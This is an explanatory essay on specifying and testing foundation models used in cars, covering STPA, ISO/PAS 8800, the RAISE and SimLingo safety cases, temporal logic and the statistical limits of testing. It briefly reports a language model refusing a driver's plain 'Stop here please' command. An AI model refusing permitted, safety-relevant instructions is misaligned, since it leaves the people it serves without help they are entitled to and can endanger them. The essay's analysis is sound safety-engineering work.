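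This example is only an illustration, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume for the sake of discussion that the remaining risk would be too high. It still shows that a feature with a low rank under ISO 26262 can be hazardous. The low rank also depended on the driver, who may not know the conditions that the feature needs. Foundation models make this mistake easier because one model can do several jobs. A carmaker might license a model to describe the scenery to passengers, give it no safety rank, and later use the same descriptions to help set the car's speed.

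### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four classes, or areas, according to whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3 by searching for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, then improving the system or restricting its use. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), they must also show that the risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets an acceptance criterion, and must set up post-release monitoring.

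*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows how a scenario can move between areas. Its software generates layouts with clutter, narrow passages or blocked views and runs a navigation system through them in simulation. If a layout makes the system break a safety limit, the scenario moves from area 3 to area 2 because engineers now know about it. It moves to area 1 once they have reduced its risk to an acceptable level.

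Whether a foundation model enlarges area 3 depends on what else changes. If the speed model did the same job as a narrow network on the same roads, it would face the same scenarios and, being more capable, might well be safe in more of them. But its developers would know less about which scenarios those were. Mohseni and colleagues give inputs outside the training distribution as an example of the unknown and unsafe, and the carmaker cannot look for gaps in pretraining data it has never seen. Tests on some roads may also reveal little about others, since *When and How Severely* (2026) found that no single noise threshold fits all driving scenarios for vision-language-action models.

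The number of scenarios also grows when a model takes instructions. Pairing a thousand street scenes with a hundred instructions gives 100,000 combinations, and passengers can give far more than a hundred instructions. After each round of retraining, tested scenes also return to the unknown classes until someone repeats the tests.

Khlaaf proposes that anyone who deploys a general multimodal model should limit its use by defining an operational design domain, and should assess the risks of each intended use separately. She compares this to aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. This would greatly reduce the carmaker's analysis, which would no longer have to cover everything the model can do. However, it would not rule out the half-hidden sign, which is well inside the speed model's existing domain.

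### Starting from commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not any part has failed. The *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018) sets out four steps. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, showing who or what sends commands and what feedback comes back. Third, they examine how each command could lead to a hazard. Fourth, they look for scenarios that would explain why this might happen. They use the results to derive constraints that the system has to satisfy.

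The analysts therefore need a list of losses and a list of commands, and they can write both without a specification of the model. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that the specified functions are safe and correct. The controller can be almost anything. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts language-model agents as controllers, alongside people, teams and computer programs.

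STPA is harder to apply to the inside of a controller when that controller is a neural network. In STPA, every controller has a process model, which is its internal picture of whatever it controls, and a control algorithm for choosing commands. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft about to land. Vibration from its unfolding legs produces a false touchdown signal, so the computer's process model records that the craft is on the ground, and the computer shuts off the thrusters in mid-air. In conventional software, an engineer could find the variable that stores "on the ground" and the line of code that acts on it, but a neural network has no such variable or line. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to controllers that learn by trial and error, reports that the steps map clearly to engineered components but need reinterpretation for trained networks.

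### The roadworks, worked through

For the speed model, the loss considered here is a death or injury. The hazard is that the car is going too fast to stop before it reaches a person in its path. The cameras send images to the model, and the model sends a maximum speed to the vehicle controller, which operates the motor and brakes. The analysis examines the command "set the maximum speed".

A command is unsafe only in a particular context, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses. A limit of 70 km/h is fine on an empty main road. Here the car is doing 70 and approaching roadworks, with people working beside the lane. STPA has four standard forms of unsafe command, and each leads to a constraint:

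| Unsafe form | What happens at the roadworks | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The model returns a sentence with no number in it, and the controller keeps the old limit of 70 | If no valid number arrives for two seconds, the controller slows the car to a preset speed and alerts the driver |
| Given, and leads to a hazard | The model returns 70 | The limit is at most 30 while people are working beside the lane |
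| Too early, too late or out of order | The model returns 30 when the car is already beside the workers | The lower limit arrives at least 97 metres before the first worker |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The model returns 30 at the sign, then 70 once the sign is out of view | The controller keeps the lower limit until something confirms the end of the roadworks |

The 97 metres is the braking distance plus the distance the car travels in the one second between model outputs. Slowing from speed v₁ to v₂ at a deceleration a takes a distance of (v₁² − v₂²)/2a, which is about 77 metres from 70 to 30 km/h at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. At 70 km/h, the car travels about another 19 metres in one second.

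The analysts found two design flaws from the control structure alone, without a specification of the model. First, a camera may not be able to read a half-hidden sign from 97 metres away. If it can't, no improvement to the model would satisfy the constraint, and the carmaker needs another source of information, such as a map of current roadworks. Second, the model receives only the latest images, so it has no record of a sign the car has passed. Ordinary software can fix this by storing the limit.

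Next come the causal scenarios. For the answer of 70, the analysts might write down four:

- The van hides the sign, or dirt on the lens blurs it, so the model's input lacks the information.
- The network treats the roadworks as deserted, because most of those in its training scenes were.
- The network registers the workers but still returns 70, because it learned a poor link between such scenes and speed.
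- The model answers "30 past the workers, then 70", and the software that reads the answer picks out the last number.

The last of these is a conventional bug that a programmer can prevent by requiring a fixed output format. The first again calls for the map, or for a check that the lens is clean. The middle two suggest adding occupied roadworks to the training scenes. Both are reasonable guesses, but the analysts cannot confirm either because nobody can inspect the network's process model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adds a class of scenario that conventional STPA does not typically consider, in which retraining, updates or wider use change the system faster than its safeguards change. An update from the speed model's supplier would be an example.

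The constraint that the speed limit is at most 30 near workers is the most important of the four and the hardest to enforce. The controller could enforce it only if something other than the model detected people working beside the lane, which is the kind of judgement the carmaker bought the model to make. The analysis also does not show which other streets would lead the model to give a dangerous answer, because analysts consider only the contexts they think of. Ten yes-or-no features of a street, such as rain or a hidden sign, make 1,024 contexts for each unsafe form, and a photograph contains far more than ten features. STPA is a worst-case method, so it does not estimate how often anything will happen.

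The unsafe forms are realistic. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tested Talk2Drive, an open-source system in which a language model turns a driver's speech into vehicle commands. They tried the same 30 spoken commands with each of four models. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. When the driver asked to slow down and move to the right lane, the speech recogniser passed on empty text in one run, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was so slow on one command that the whole process took 105 seconds, enough time for a car at 50 km/h to travel almost 1.5 kilometres.

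Feakins and colleagues offer these as proof that such failures can occur, not as an estimate of how often they do. All four models are from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was already very old when they tested it. Newer models may well refuse less and answer faster, but an engineer would still have to decide what the car does when no usable command arrives.

### RAISE and the SimLingo driving model

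*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents RAISE, an attempt to adapt ISO 26262's risk assessment, rather than STPA, to a vehicle that takes instructions. RAISE is a method for building safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Yu and colleagues tried it on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model from the self-driving company Wayve and its academic partners.

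*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to drive from camera images in the CARLA simulator. The model was also trained on a task called Action Dreaming, in which it predicts the movement that would carry out an instruction, even a dangerous one such as driving into an object, but the car does not make the movement. A flag in the prompt turns this mode on. When the flag is off, the model is supposed to reject unsafe instructions.

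Yu and colleagues began with a HARA, for which they needed a list of functions. They chose five: processing the camera's information properly, reaching the destination, commenting on the driving, aligning language with actions, and rejecting dangerous instructions. They then listed nine operational scenarios: being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, keeping a constant speed, slowing down, stopping, and reversing. For each scenario, they considered what would happen if a function malfunctioned and rated the risk.

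An ordinary HARA covers only what goes wrong. Yu and colleagues added "safe events", the expected outcomes when the system carries out a harmless instruction in one of the nine scenarios. These need no risk rating. Their stated reason for the addition is modest: the vehicle has to accept safe instructions to reach its destination without collecting too many of the simulator's penalty points. The Talk2Drive test supplies a better one, since a car that rejects every instruction will also reject "stop". (In STPA this would count as a command not given, so the addition mainly fills a gap in HARA.)

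They used this analysis to build two reusable argument patterns, one for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Both patterns split the claim by scenario, so an analyst must provide evidence for each scenario, such as intersections or overtaking. In the finished safety case, these claims support the top-level claim that SimLingo is safe enough to use.

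The separate claim about rejection is a strength of Yu and colleagues' patterns. Khlaaf complains that AI developers equate safety with alignment, meaning that the system does what people intend, whereas safety engineers are concerned with harm even when a system does exactly that. For example, a car that reverses into a pedestrian on request has followed its instructions and still caused harm. The patterns make such harm harder to overlook, because evidence that a car obeys instructions does not support the claim that it rejects the ones it should.

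The scenarios are less convincing. Yu and colleagues picked them by hand as things a vehicle normally does, and all but the intersection are manoeuvres. None includes a pedestrian, roadworks, bad weather or an ambiguous instruction. Renz and colleagues list 22 types of scenario in SimLingo's training data, including construction zones and a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked vehicle. The patterns also depend on somebody labelling each instruction as safe or dangerous in its context. "Turn left" is harmless at an empty junction but deadly in front of a bus, and telling the two cases apart is most of the problem. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that safety depends on context, and they leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions to future work.

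The published evidence about SimLingo does not support the claims very well either. Renz and colleagues trained it to reject unsafe instructions but report no rejection rate. The nearest figure, a 72.96% success rate in Action Dreaming, is evidence that the model follows instructions, because it measures how often the predicted movement matched the instruction, including instructions to hit things. They also show the model failing to follow "Do a U-Turn", a concept absent from its training, although U-turns are one of the nine scenarios in which RAISE calls for evidence that the model accepts safe instructions.

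SimLingo's general driving was the best at the time on its benchmark of 220 simulated routes, each about 150 metres long. It completed 67.27% of the routes without an infraction. On the other third, it hit something, broke a traffic rule or did not finish, which is hard to reconcile with "sufficiently safe" even in a simulator.

Nobody in either project tested the model on a road. Yu and colleagues state in their safety case that SimLingo runs in CARLA, with a camera as its sensor and other road users who behave randomly. A carmaker could reuse the two patterns for a real vehicle, but it would have to draw up its own list of scenarios and replace all the evidence.

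## Writing requirements for a model that already exists

The hazard analysis produced the constraint that the limit must be at most 30 while people are working beside the lane. The carmaker cannot hand this constraint to a programmer to implement. Another company did most of the speed model's training before the constraint was written, and writing it down does not change the model's parameters. The carmaker can still test the model against it, and perhaps use it as a reason to restrict or reject the model. Requirements written after training can narrow the model's job, specify what its data must contain, state properties that every answer must have, or set a standard by comparison with people, but none of them states the right speed for most streets.

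### Narrowing the job and constraining the answers

The easiest change is to narrow what the model has to do. The carmaker could limit it to dry roads in daylight, have it pick from eight fixed speeds instead of writing text, or exclude roadworks from the operational design domain. But if roadworks are excluded, some part of the car still has to recognise them so that the driver can take over, and a half-hidden sign is just as hard to recognise. Within the remaining domain, the model's answers are as unspecified as before.

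Properties of the answers go a little further. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend writing them as a contract, which pairs assumptions about a component's surroundings with properties its outputs should have. (Their October 2026 proposal grew out of the meeting in Japan where specialists discussed data as a de facto specification.) For the speed model, the assumptions might be a clean lens and a road inside the operational design domain. The properties might be these:

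- Every answer consists of two numbers and arrives within a second.
- The speed is between 0 and 80 km/h.
- The following distance is at least what the car covers in two seconds at that speed.
- Adding rain to a picture never raises the speed.

A tester can check the last one with pairs of pictures, without knowing the right speed for either. While the car is driving, ordinary software can also reject answers that break the first three. But an answer of 70 km/h and 40 metres at the roadworks still passes, as it did with the 80 km/h cap alone. A model that returns 10 km/h and 100 metres on every street also passes, although it would be too cautious to sell.

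### From a vehicle requirement to a dataset

The car industry's guidance on specifying data is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components and leaves hazard analysis to those standards, so it starts from safety requirements that vehicle engineers have already assigned to the AI system. ISO considers it impossible to give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The document therefore concentrates on principles for building a safety argument for each project.

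Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, worked through an example for the British standards body BSI. The component is a conventional network that finds road signs in camera images. The requirements for stop signs pass down four levels:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Miss no more than a permitted number of stop signs per 1,000 miles |
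| AI system | Detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position |
| Model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage to the sign |
| Dataset | Contain equal numbers of each type of sign, and examples of every viable combination of those conditions |

(Mean average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the model finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it locates them.)

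An assessor can follow these links in both directions, which is an improvement over a bare collection of pictures, but each step down loses some information. A model could meet the 95% requirement by missing every stop sign in one frame out of twenty, which would hardly affect the car, or by missing one sign out of twenty in every frame, which would let the car drive through a junction without stopping. The single precision score hides more, because good performance on one of its components can make up for poor performance on another. Hawkins therefore asks for a justification that the 0.90 threshold satisfies the requirements above it.

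The dataset requirement is hard to meet even for this narrow task. The conditions Hawkins lists have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Showing each of the 43 types of sign in every combination would take at least 74,304 pictures, and the original collection has about 52,000. Not every combination is viable, and Hawkins removes or merges some types of sign, but gaps remain. For example, there are too few pictures with heavy rain, so the developers add synthetic ones. They use generative AI to add rain and glare and check a random sample of the results, so part of this model's specification comes from another model.

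*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) questions the top of the table, arguing that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into testable targets for the AI component, and that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves while a person stays ready to take over. The objection is stronger for the speed model. Engineers can count missed stop signs, but the speed model gives an answer every second, and that answer may be 2 km/h or 40 km/h too high. Before setting a target, the carmaker would have to decide how far off an answer must be to count as an error.

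Requirements can also change once developers see what the model does. Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers have to tell the vehicle engineers if the AI system does not meet a requirement or meets it only for some inputs. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies the guidance to software that estimates a battery's charge, notes that the requirement itself may then need adjusting. Adjusting it is sensible if the vehicle compensates, for instance by driving more slowly in fog. Otherwise, the developers have only rewritten the requirement to describe what the model already does.

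### From a gap in the data to a hazard

To decide what the data must contain, developers need an account of how missing data causes harm. ISO/PAS 8800 supplies one in its causal model, a chain that Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, quote and analyse. A triggering condition activates a fault or functional insufficiency in the AI component, the result is an AI error, and the error can spread through the AI system until the vehicle behaves hazardously. Applied to the speed model, with the data gap added at the start, it might run as follows:

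1. Nearly all the roadworks in the 40,000 road scenes are deserted, which is a dataset insufficiency.
2. The tuned model has learned to give roadworks an ordinary speed, which is a functional insufficiency.
3. The car meets roadworks with people beside the lane, which is the triggering condition.
4. The model returns 70, which is the AI error.
5. The controller applies the 70, and the car is going too fast to stop.

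According to Hawkins, developers must look for dataset insufficiencies that could lead to a safety requirement being violated, write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate them, and keep the safety and dataset requirements traceable to each other. The carmaker might require 2,000 scenes with people working beside the lane, covering every combination of light and weather in its domain. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) proposes turning the desired properties of a dataset into measurable quantities of this kind. Driving datasets already come with comparable figures, such as a minimum number of different traffic signs or labels for partly hidden objects.

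Even with all 2,000 scenes, the model may learn to slow down only for workers in orange jackets.

Links in the middle of the chain are also hard to confirm. Priyadershi and colleagues at Nvidia disturbed 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, including fog, rain and changes in brightness, and recorded how far a vision-language-action model's planned path moved. Comparing clean and disturbed clips showed an effect for all seven disturbances, but a causal graph fitted to the results connected only three of them to the path. An attempt to infer the cause of an error from downstream signals did no better than chance. SHAP, a popular method that ranks inputs by their influence on a result, put the true cause in its top five in about half of the failures they checked, but a ranking doesn't show the chain of steps from cause to failure.

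These researchers had introduced the disturbances themselves, so they knew the right answers. An investigator of a real collision would not know them, and would also have to trace the error one step further back, to the training data. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), which applied a similar chain to neural networks, already listed poor explainability as a limit on the causal analysis. The chain is still useful before release for thinking of data worth collecting.

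### Pretraining data that nobody can inspect

The carmaker chose the 40,000 scenes. No heading in the table of contents of ISO/PAS 8800 concerns pretrained models or training data that a developer cannot inspect. Its detailed method for deriving requirements is for supervised learning, where each example comes with the right answer. ISO states that the document covers the principles of well-understood kinds of machine learning without going into specific methods such as deep neural networks. In an August 2024 draft, an informative annex, which contains advice and no obligations, has a heading for transfer learning, the reuse of a network trained for another task.

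Hawkins summarises the rules on data as applying to "the datasets used in the development of the AI system". Read literally, this includes the billions of pictures and sentences used to pretrain the speed model, which the carmaker cannot analyse for gaps. The alternative is to treat the pretrained parameters as a starting point and apply the rules only to data collected afterwards. The developers in Hawkins's example do this. They start from a network previously used in a self-driving truck, arguing that the truck and the new vehicle meet sufficiently similar scenes, and none of the example's five data requirements covers the truck's training pictures.

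That is probably good enough for a sign detector, because somebody knows what the truck was for, and the developers then train and test the network on tens of thousands of signs. The carmaker can't make the same argument for the speed model, because it has seen only one of the two sets of data and so can't show that they are similar.

Feakins and colleagues, who tested the Talk2Drive voice-control system, reach a similar conclusion about models that a carmaker can use only through another company's service. They note that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, its term for AI behaviour that matches human values and people's intent for the system. One measure it suggests, "value specification", in practice means writing instructions in the prompt, which they consider unproven in safety-critical uses until someone tests it in context. Another, "reward modelling", means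 further training, which is expensive and which the supplier is usually better placed to do. They judge the existing solutions incomplete for language models in vehicles.

This may change, because ISO decided in February 2026 to revise the document and in October registered a successor project, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*. Part 2 will contain general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts will cover particular methods. A part on pretrained models would fit this plan, but the project's published scope mentions only machine learning in general.

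### Comparison with people

If nobody can specify the right speed, the carmaker can at least name the people whose judgement counts. Hawkins does this for fog, requiring the sign detector to be no worse at spotting stop signs than a competent human driver. The evidence is that the selected model keeps its precision of 0.90 until artificial haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. This result covers only the model, so completing the comparison would require deciding which drivers count as competent and showing them the same hazy pictures.

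For the speed model, the carmaker might ask ten experienced drivers to set a speed for each of 2,000 new scenes. The model would pass if its speed exceeded the drivers' median by more than 10 km/h in at most 1% of the scenes. Makers of diagnostic software similarly compare their products with clinicians. This test covers scenes for which no rule exists and gives a clear result.

The requirement limits the error rate but not which scenes the errors occur in. One per cent of 2,000 is 20 scenes, and all 20 could be roadworks with people in them. The carmaker could set a separate limit for roadworks, but only because it already knows that roadworks matter. The standard also includes the drivers' bad habits. If most of the drivers go past schools too fast, a model that does the same will pass the test.

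### One requirement in words and in logic

Zheng and colleagues argue that a phrase such as "maintain a safe distance" becomes precise only once someone spells out the context, the uncertainty and the assumptions behind it. Engineers who want a computer to check a requirement over time often write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens before, after or until something else. A requirement for the speed model might read:

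*When a pedestrian is likely to cross ahead of the car, the model shall lower its limit to 30 km/h or less within two seconds and keep it there until the situation is over.*

In temporal logic, this becomes

G ( cross → F≤2 ( (limit ≤ 30) W over ) ).

G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if … then". F≤2 means "at some moment within the next two seconds". W, called weak until, means that the condition on its left holds until the one on its right becomes true, or for ever if the right-hand condition never does. *Cross* is true when a pedestrian is likely to cross, and *over* is true when that person has crossed, has turned away or is behind the car.

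The English leaves open whether *over* must eventually become true, but the translation has to settle it. The ordinary "until" of temporal logic would require *over* to become true eventually. If a pedestrian then stood at the kerb for the rest of the recording, the model would break its requirement however low the model kept the limit.

A computer can check the formula instantly against a log of the drive if the log records whether each term was true at each moment. Checking *limit ≤ 30* only requires comparing two numbers, but the engineers have to define *cross*. They could try "within two metres of the kerb and moving towards it", but this leaves out a child about to run from behind a parked van. It also includes people walking up to a bus stop, so the car would crawl through every town centre. Waiting to see who crosses doesn't help either, because someone who was likely to cross may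 stop at the last moment.

"Likely" suggests a probability, so the engineers could define *cross* as "the chance of crossing within three seconds is above 20%". But that chance depends on what the forecaster knows, so two good forecasters with different cameras could disagree about the same person. In practice, another neural network would estimate it. The formula would still define order and timing exactly, but its meaning would depend on that network, which has no specification either.

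### Using foundation models to draft specifications

Writing hundreds of such formulas is slow and needs specialists. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025) propose giving part of the work to language models through REACT, a system from NASA's Ames research centre. An engineer enters a requirement in plain English, and a language model rewrites it in a restricted form of English that can be read only one way. Since the original is often ambiguous, the model produces several candidates. REACT then shows the engineer sequences of events that some candidates allow and others forbid, and the engineer accepts or rejects each sequence until one candidate is left. Conventional software translates that candidate into temporal logic, checks it for conflicts with other requirements and generates tests.

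For the pedestrian requirement, REACT could show the engineer a recording in which someone waits at the kerb throughout and the limit stays at 30. By accepting it, the engineer would rule out the ordinary "until" without needing to know the notation.

Mavridou and colleagues illustrate the process with an experimental rover that must "continue to move" along a path and reach a traffic cone. They explain the requirement as a guarantee that the rover will eventually reach the cone. A rover that stopped for an hour on the way would satisfy that guarantee, but arguably not the requirement as worded in English. They describe their work as a research idea and report no measurements, so it is unknown how often the candidates include the intended meaning or how much time engineers would save.

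The living assurance specification that Zheng and colleagues propose has a wider scope. Engineers would use it from design through operation as a single machine-readable collection of contracts, constraints, safety properties and assumptions about the surroundings. For example, a foundation model might extract a rule about roadworks from traffic law. The collection would link that rule to the tests that exercise it, the formula that expresses it and the runtime monitor that enforces it, and engineers would revise the collection when they discover in operation a condition they had missed. This would restore much of the traceability table from the braking project, although its code entry would still be the whole network. Zheng and colleagues present the specification as a long-term objective. They have yet to resolve how to express uncertainty, how to settle conflicts between requirements from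 different sources, and how the collection should change over time.

### Whether this is circular

If a language model drafts the requirements for another model, a model that has no specification itself is helping to set the standard. Zheng and colleagues let the foundation model propose a formula, program or proof, but accept it only if it passes a check by an independent tool, such as a theorem prover or a simulator. If the check fails, the tool returns a counterexample and the model tries again. This removes the need to trust the model, but users must still trust the checker and whatever it checks against.

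This answers the objection wherever a formal standard already exists. If a model translates a formula into code for a runtime monitor, a tool can compare the two. A tool can't compare a formula with its English source in the same way, because the English has no formal meaning. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a generated formula can be valid and still misrepresent its source or omit an important exception, and they rely on human review, among other checks, to catch this. REACT makes that review easier, but it shows only the differences between its candidates. If "pedestrian" means somebody on foot in every candidate, no sequence will include a wheelchair user, so nothing will prompt the engineer to consider one.

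The circularity is worse when a foundation model decides whether a term such as *cross* is true, since no theorem prover can check that decision. In the rover example by Mavridou and colleagues, the monitor counts the cone as reached when CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption, gives a score above 0.4. A similar monitor for the speed model could overlook the same pedestrians as the speed model does. The car would then appear in the log never to have broken the requirement.

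Zheng and colleagues recognise this problem, writing that if perception omits a pedestrian, later reasoning may be "formally correct with respect to a world model that is wrong". They want each component to pass on its uncertainty and the evidence behind its output, and to report "unknown" when its assumptions fail. They also call for research on whether different sensors agree. Until that research is done, the carmaker could have people label *cross* in a sample of recordings and measure how often the monitor's model is wrong, especially where the speed model is wrong too. ISO states that ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that use AI, so the document offers little help with this.

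## How much testing can show

Suppose the carmaker runs the speed model on 2,000 new scenes, compares its answers with those of ten experienced drivers, and finds no dangerous error. The model may still make such errors, but too rarely for one to have appeared in the test. We can calculate how rare they must be, provided the tests meet certain conditions, which are hard to meet with a pretrained model.

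### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the model fails a test. Assume that the testers draw each scene at random from those the car will meet in use, and that the result of one test has no bearing on the next. The model passes a single test with probability 1 − p, so it passes n in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would give such a run a chance below 5%, and say with 95% confidence that the true value is lower. The borderline case is

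(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very nearly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

Showing that p is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 2,995 tests with no failures. If the testers allow one failure, they need about 4,700 tests, and if they allow two, about 6,300. They also have to choose the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the results look good enough will sometimes accept a bad model.

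A carmaker can run 3,000 tests, but they prove little about a model that answers once a second. If the model passes them all, the carmaker can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At 3,600 answers an hour, the model could still average nearly 3.6 wrong answers an hour. Showing with the same confidence that it gives fewer than one dangerous answer in 10,000 hours of driving would take about 108 million tests without a dangerous answer.

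Aviation requirements are far stricter. The one quoted most often for critical equipment on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. But demonstrating by testing that the equipment meets the requirement would mean running it for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure.

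In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli at NASA did a similar calculation for a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

They also considered a shortcut, which is to plot how the failure rate falls as developers fix each bug and extend the line to the final version. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Developers find the most frequent bugs first, so each later one takes longer to find, and fixing it improves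 the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Testing is more feasible for a system that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.32 years rather than 1.14 million, though they doubt that many real-time systems are like this. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at its strictest level,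 while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Computing time is also a smaller obstacle than it was in the 1990s. A data centre can run the speed model on millions of recorded pictures overnight. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after 20 years and found that cheap computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. The doubt is then about other things, such as whether the test equipment works properly and whether anyone can reliably tell a right answer from a wrong one. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

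### What prior knowledge adds

The 3/p rule uses nothing but the test results, and engineers usually know more than that about a component. A Bayesian estimate lets them include it. They write down how likely they think each possible failure rate is, and then update those beliefs with the results. For a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that it will run for another t hours as

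((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe the engineers' beliefs before the test. Somebody with no prior knowledge can set a to 1 and b to 0, which leaves t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, such a person should give the system an even chance of surviving another 1,000.

Suppose the carmaker wants an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. If a is still 1, b must be 999,000. The engineers must therefore start out as confident as if they had already watched the system run for 999,000 hours without failure. The formula is sound, but the test adds only the last 0.1% of the hours, so the result depends almost entirely on what the engineers believed beforehand.

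Strong beliefs about a new brake can be reasonable, because engineers change a trusted design a little at a time and build in a margin for stresses greater than the part will meet. Littlewood and Strigini found neither argument reliable for software, which has no clear equivalent of stress and no accepted measure of how similar two programs are. A good record with earlier products gives only limited confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and nobody knew anything about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90% after eight successes. A supplier of foundation models could hardly claim even that much, since a new version may differ from the last in size, training data and tuning, and few people would know whether the earlier versions had met a reliability target.

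Prior beliefs are also uncertain. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) notes that experts can rarely be certain of a reliability claim. Suppose an engineer is 95% sure that the speed model fails less than once in 1,000 scenes. In the worst case, the model always fails if the engineer is wrong, and fails once in 1,000 scenes if the engineer is right. The chance of failure in the next scene is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. Strengthening the claim to one in a million, with the same 95% confidence, would hardly change this number, because almost all of it comes from the 5% doubt.

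### Driverless miles in 2026

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. A single death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the fleet's death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars.

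At the time, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million at the end of March (Waymo, 2026). At that rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, the fleet must have passed 275 million in July.

Passing that distance is not enough to meet Kalra and Paddock's criterion, which also requires that nobody died. Waymo's main comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together. The company reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. Although three is a small number, the result is strong, because even a cautious upper bound on the rate is about 0.03 crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers.

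Crashes with any injury are more common, so evidence about them arrived much sooner. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison by Kusano and colleagues that found an 80% reduction after only 7.1 million miles. Waymo's current figure is 82%.

Such an average can hide large differences. In Waymo's data, the reduction in injury crashes is 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections but 48% for front-to-rear collisions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety separately studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) puts the study's overall rate at 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, the fleet crashed at a higher rate than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*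 (2026).

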